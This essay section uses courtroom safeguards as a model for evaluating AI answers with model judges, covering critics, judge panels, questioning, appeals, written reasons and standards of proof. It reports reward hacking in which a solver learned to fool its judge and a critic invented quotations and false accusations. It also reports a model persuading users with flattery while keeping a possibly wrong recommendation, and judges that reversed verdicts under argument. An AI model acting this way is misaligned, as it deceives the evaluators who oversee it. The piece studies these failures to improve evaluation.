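Training can make this worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver got a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected it, whether or not the answer was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic, its accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and stayed there.

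The critic also learned to fool the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It objected to trivial ambiguities in the questions. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every time.

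In their blog post about the work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that used bold and capital letters and declared a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case regardless of guilt. In training, they can tolerate a dishonest critic if the solver improves, because they discard the critic afterwards. An evaluator who relies on each verdict cannot tolerate one, because whenever a false objection succeeds, the judge rejects a correct answer.

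An evaluator can measure this harm by having the critic review right and wrong answers under the same instructions, then randomly assigning whether the judge sees the critique. The benefit is the fall in the acceptance rate for wrong answers (*W*), and the harm is the fall in the rate for right answers (*R*). A critique that lowers both rates raises accuracy only if the share of right answers is below Δ*W* / (Δ*R* + Δ*W*), which is the threshold from the mole study applied in reverse.

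In the invented example, critiques cut *W* from 60% to 29%. If they also cut *R* from 90% to 81%, the threshold is 31/(9 + 31), or about 77%. Accuracy then rises from 65% to 76% if half the answers are right, but falls from 85% to 80% if 90% are right. Discrimination (*d′*) improves from about 1.0 to 1.4 in both cases, so the critic may still be worthwhile for an auditor mainly concerned with missed errors. Detecting a fall in *R* from 90% to 80% takes about 200 judgements of right answers per group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates.

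Another group should see a sham objection, such as a vague warning that the reasoning contains a serious mistake. If this lowers *R* and *W* about as much as the real critiques do, the judge is reacting to the presence of an objection, not its content.

If false objections succeed too often, the evaluator can limit the length of critiques, require each one to identify a specific claim and the evidence against it, and let the critic agree with an answer. A length limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle fault. The evaluator can also let the answering model reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, replies made almost no difference with capable judges, whose verdicts with and without them matched 94% to 99% of the time. But when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning first, adding a reply restored the solver's accuracy almost to its level with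 the stronger judge.

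## Reaching a verdict with panels, questioning and standards of proof

Courts have further safeguards for reaching a decision once a judge has read the case for an answer and any case against it. They seat several jurors, let lawyers question witnesses, give written reasons for many rulings and require a certain standard of proof. Each has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

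### Panels of judges

A criminal jury in England or the United States usually has twelve members, partly so that one person's mistake or prejudice cannot settle the case. The AI counterpart is a panel of judges who vote on the same answer. Suppose three judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently. The majority accepts a wrong answer when two or all three of them do:

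3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the extra votes add nothing and the rate stays at 30%.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches zero. In the image experiment by Cai and colleagues, model judges accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that came with explanations. Three independent judges with that rate would accept about 78% of them by majority vote, and a larger panel would accept even more.

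Language models also tend to repeat one another's mistakes, which removes much of the benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

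The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so errors in the answer key may partly explain this. But even where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

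Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better response in 400 pairs with known labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
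| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three independent judges who were each 92% accurate would reach 98% by majority vote. GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok gained only about one point from voting together, although they come from different companies. Adding weaker models more than doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes, but the mixed panel was still less accurate than those three alone. On a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed panel did best (71.3%), and a majority vote of the three leading models (68.0%) was less accurate than those models were on average (71%). An evaluator therefore can't choose a panel on accuracy alone or independence alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the voting rule on a small set of trusted labels first.

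Panels can also make a study look larger than it is. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and compared two sets of responses using ten judges' votes. They found a significant difference in 79% of the draws when they treated every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The sample sizes calculated earlier should therefore be measured in answers rather than votes.

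Judges on a panel usually read the same explanation, which gives them another shared reason to go wrong. An evaluator could have one judge see only the answer, another read the explanation and a third look up sources. This would remove one cause of shared errors, although it is untested here. Adding people may also help. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on the same sentences were worth four to six independent votes, but the answer key came from the same pool of people, so the estimate may be too high.

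### Questioning the model

An opposing lawyer can cross-examine a witness to look for contradictions, gaps and reasons to lie. A judge of AI answers can likewise ask the model to clarify or defend what it wrote.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied professionals who questioned an AI's recommendations. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments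 and appeals to the working relationship.

Walsh describes the model's replies but does not report how often consultants accepted wrong recommendations, or compare these consultants with others who asked no questions. The study therefore shows that questioning can prompt more persuasion, but not how much harm this does. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps the larger group from which the 72 came. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, the choice the model kept defending was not necessarily a mistake.

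Models can also yield too easily to objections. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer. The model was more likely to adopt that answer when it was presented as a user's objection than when the model compared the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made an objection more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong.

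So whether a model keeps or changes its answer under questioning is not good evidence about whether the answer is right. Suppose a model stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when a judge questions it. The likelihood ratio, calculated as it was earlier for corroboration, is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right before questioning, the model's defense of it would raise that chance to only 72%.

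A cross-examiner does better by bringing facts the witness doesn't control, such as phone records or an earlier statement. In the "21 Guns" example, the model's own check only repeated its claim, but the album's track list and the video's cast list could have exposed both mistakes. Walsh similarly advises people to check facts outside the chat.

Long replies make this checking harder. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026). The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. The experiments did not test whether judges could spot wrong answers, but they give evaluators a reason to limit reply length and ask for one checkable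 claim at a time.

A conversation won't necessarily make readers suspicious of a false claim either. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated a model that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that argued against it. However, telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Giving that instruction is the nearest thing to putting a witness under oath, but an auditor may not be able to control what the model is told.

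### Challenging the verdict

Someone may also challenge the judge's decision. In court, a losing party can appeal but usually has to identify an error in the decision. A model judge may reverse its decision even when no one has identified an error.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges choosing the better of two responses to each of 100 prompts. The judges changed only two of 200 verdicts when they were given the same prompt again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When a follow-up message argued for the response they had rejected, they reversed 49% of their verdicts. The reversal rate was highest, at 74%, for messages that invoked experts.

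Most of the reversals (64%) moved the verdict away from the human preference. At first, 68% of verdicts matched that preference, and the challenges reversed 45% of these and 54% of the others. By these rates, a verdict that survived the challenge was only slightly more likely to match the human preference, at about 72%, up from 68%.

A second version of the test chose which response to support regardless of the judge's first verdict. The judges then reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but moved away from the supported response about as often as towards it, which suggests that the arguments didn't persuade them. Being challenged may just have made their verdicts less stable. The study covers only two older models from one company and includes no factual answers, so an evaluator should repeat it with the judge they plan to use and with answers already marked right or wrong.

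That test should include the neutral request as a control and challenge right and wrong verdicts equally often. The aim is for the judge to reverse wrong verdicts much more often than right ones.

### Written reasons

Written reasons show an appeal court which facts and rules the lower court relied on. Juries in England and the United States usually give no reasons, so their mistakes are harder to find. A model judge can easily write a reason for every verdict, and a reviewer can look up the facts it cites.

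But the reasons may only justify a decision already made, as jurors might build a story after choosing a verdict. One defence is to record the evidence before deciding, as in the experiment with locked notes. Asking for reasoning before the verdict, though, doesn't guarantee a better decision. When Kohli's nine judges reasoned step by step first, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2% and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

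Dutta and Moharir found further signs of after-the-fact justification. When their judges reversed a verdict, the new explanation overlapped with the old one by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means complete overlap. They take this to suggest that the judges were inventing new reasons instead of correcting their earlier ones. But low overlap is weak evidence for that, because an argument for one response should differ from an argument for the other. A useful baseline would be how much the wording changes when a judge explains the same verdict twice.

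A more direct test is to change a fact that the judge cites as its reason. Suppose the judge is given a population table showing that Brazil has half of the continent's people, and cites this when it rejects the model's answer. The evaluator can change the figure to 70%, start a new session and ask again. If the judge still rejects the answer, the stated reason probably did not decide the verdict, although the judge might have had another good reason or distrusted the altered table.

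The judge's reasons are also explanations that can sound good and be wrong, so reviewers should check a cited fact before deciding whether the reasons are convincing.

### The standard of proof

Civil courts in England and the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An evaluator can likewise set a standard by weighing how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be.

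Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *A* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *B* the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pB*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pB*, which gives

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 50%, much like the civil standard. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as a ratio of harms, this would give a threshold of 91%, but courts generally avoid attaching a number to reasonable doubt.

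This calculation works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the answers a judge rates at 90% are right. The judges that Dutta and Moharir tested stated an average confidence of 89%, but their verdicts matched human preferences only 67% of the time. If the same gap applied to factual answers, an evaluator could easily treat answers that were right 67% of the time as close to the threshold and accept them. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong acceptance and 1 for each wrong rejection, accepting 100 such answers would give a total penalty of 297, while rejecting them all would give 67.

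To calibrate a judge, the evaluator can group answers with known labels by the judge's stated confidence and use the share of right answers in each group as the probability for that confidence level. A yes-or-no verdict also provides a probability, because the chance that an accepted answer is right is 100% minus false trust. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. False trust is then 12.5%, so an accepted answer has an 87.5% chance of being right, and one acceptance by this judge doesn't meet the 90% standard. If three such judges all accepted the answer, its chance of being right would be 98.4% if they were independent, but still 87.5% if they always voted alike.

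In Kohli's experiment, a unanimous label was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when any judge disagreed. With 319 unanimous items, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 94%, so unanimity may fall short of a 90% standard. An evaluator who assumed the judges erred independently would have expected almost no errors among the unanimous labels.

An evaluator doesn't always have to accept or reject an answer. A criminal court that has doubts must acquit, although a jury that cannot agree may lead to a new trial. An evaluator can leave the answer undecided and send it to an expert. Suppose the expert is always right and each check costs *u*, with *A* = 9 and *B* = 1 as before. The cheapest policy is then:

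- reject the answer if *p* < *u*
- accept it if *p* > 1 − *u*/9
- leave it undecided in between

If *u* is 0.3, the evaluator should reject answers that are less than 30% likely to be correct, accept those above about 97% and have the expert check the rest. The option to check raises the threshold for acceptance above the 90% that would apply without it. Once *u* reaches 0.9, checking is never better than deciding immediately. Experts also make mistakes, and accounting for these would narrow the range of answers worth checking.

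*Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method that Kohli describes, uses a model judge's confidence to decide which cases go to people. Disagreement between judges could serve the same purpose. When challenged, Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed 75% of their verdicts if they had initially disagreed and 43% if they had agreed. But sending only disputed answers to experts would miss errors that all the judges share, so experts should also review a random sample of unanimous verdicts. The evaluator should report how many answers remain undecided, as with fingerprint examiners' "inconclusive" verdicts.

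### Limits of the courtroom comparison

The long history of these safeguards is weak evidence that they improve accuracy. Courts rarely learn for certain whether a verdict was right, and they have other aims, such as treating the parties fairly and ending disputes. Written reasons, for example, may be worth having in court because the losing side deserves an explanation, even if writing them never changes a decision.

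An evaluator can test each safeguard on cases with planted errors or other known answers. The evaluator can also ask the model the same question a hundred times, or have a fresh copy of a model judge read the same case without the explanation, whereas a court cannot retry a case before the same jurors with no memory of the first trial.

Some legal safeguards depend on traits of human witnesses that models may not share. A witness to a robbery saw something at a particular time and place, so a lawyer can ask about the lighting or the distance. A model that answers a factual question from its training has no comparable viewpoint to ask about. Witnesses also have a reason to be careful because they can be prosecuted for perjury, and there is no clear equivalent for a model.

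Training creates a larger difference between witnesses and models. Witnesses may prepare with a lawyer, but they don't practise in front of the same jury thousands of times and keep whatever wins its approval. A model may have done something close to this if its developers trained it on verdicts from the judge now evaluating it, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones this judge misses. The evaluator should keep at least one judge out of training and measure how often that judge accepts wrong answers from the finished model.
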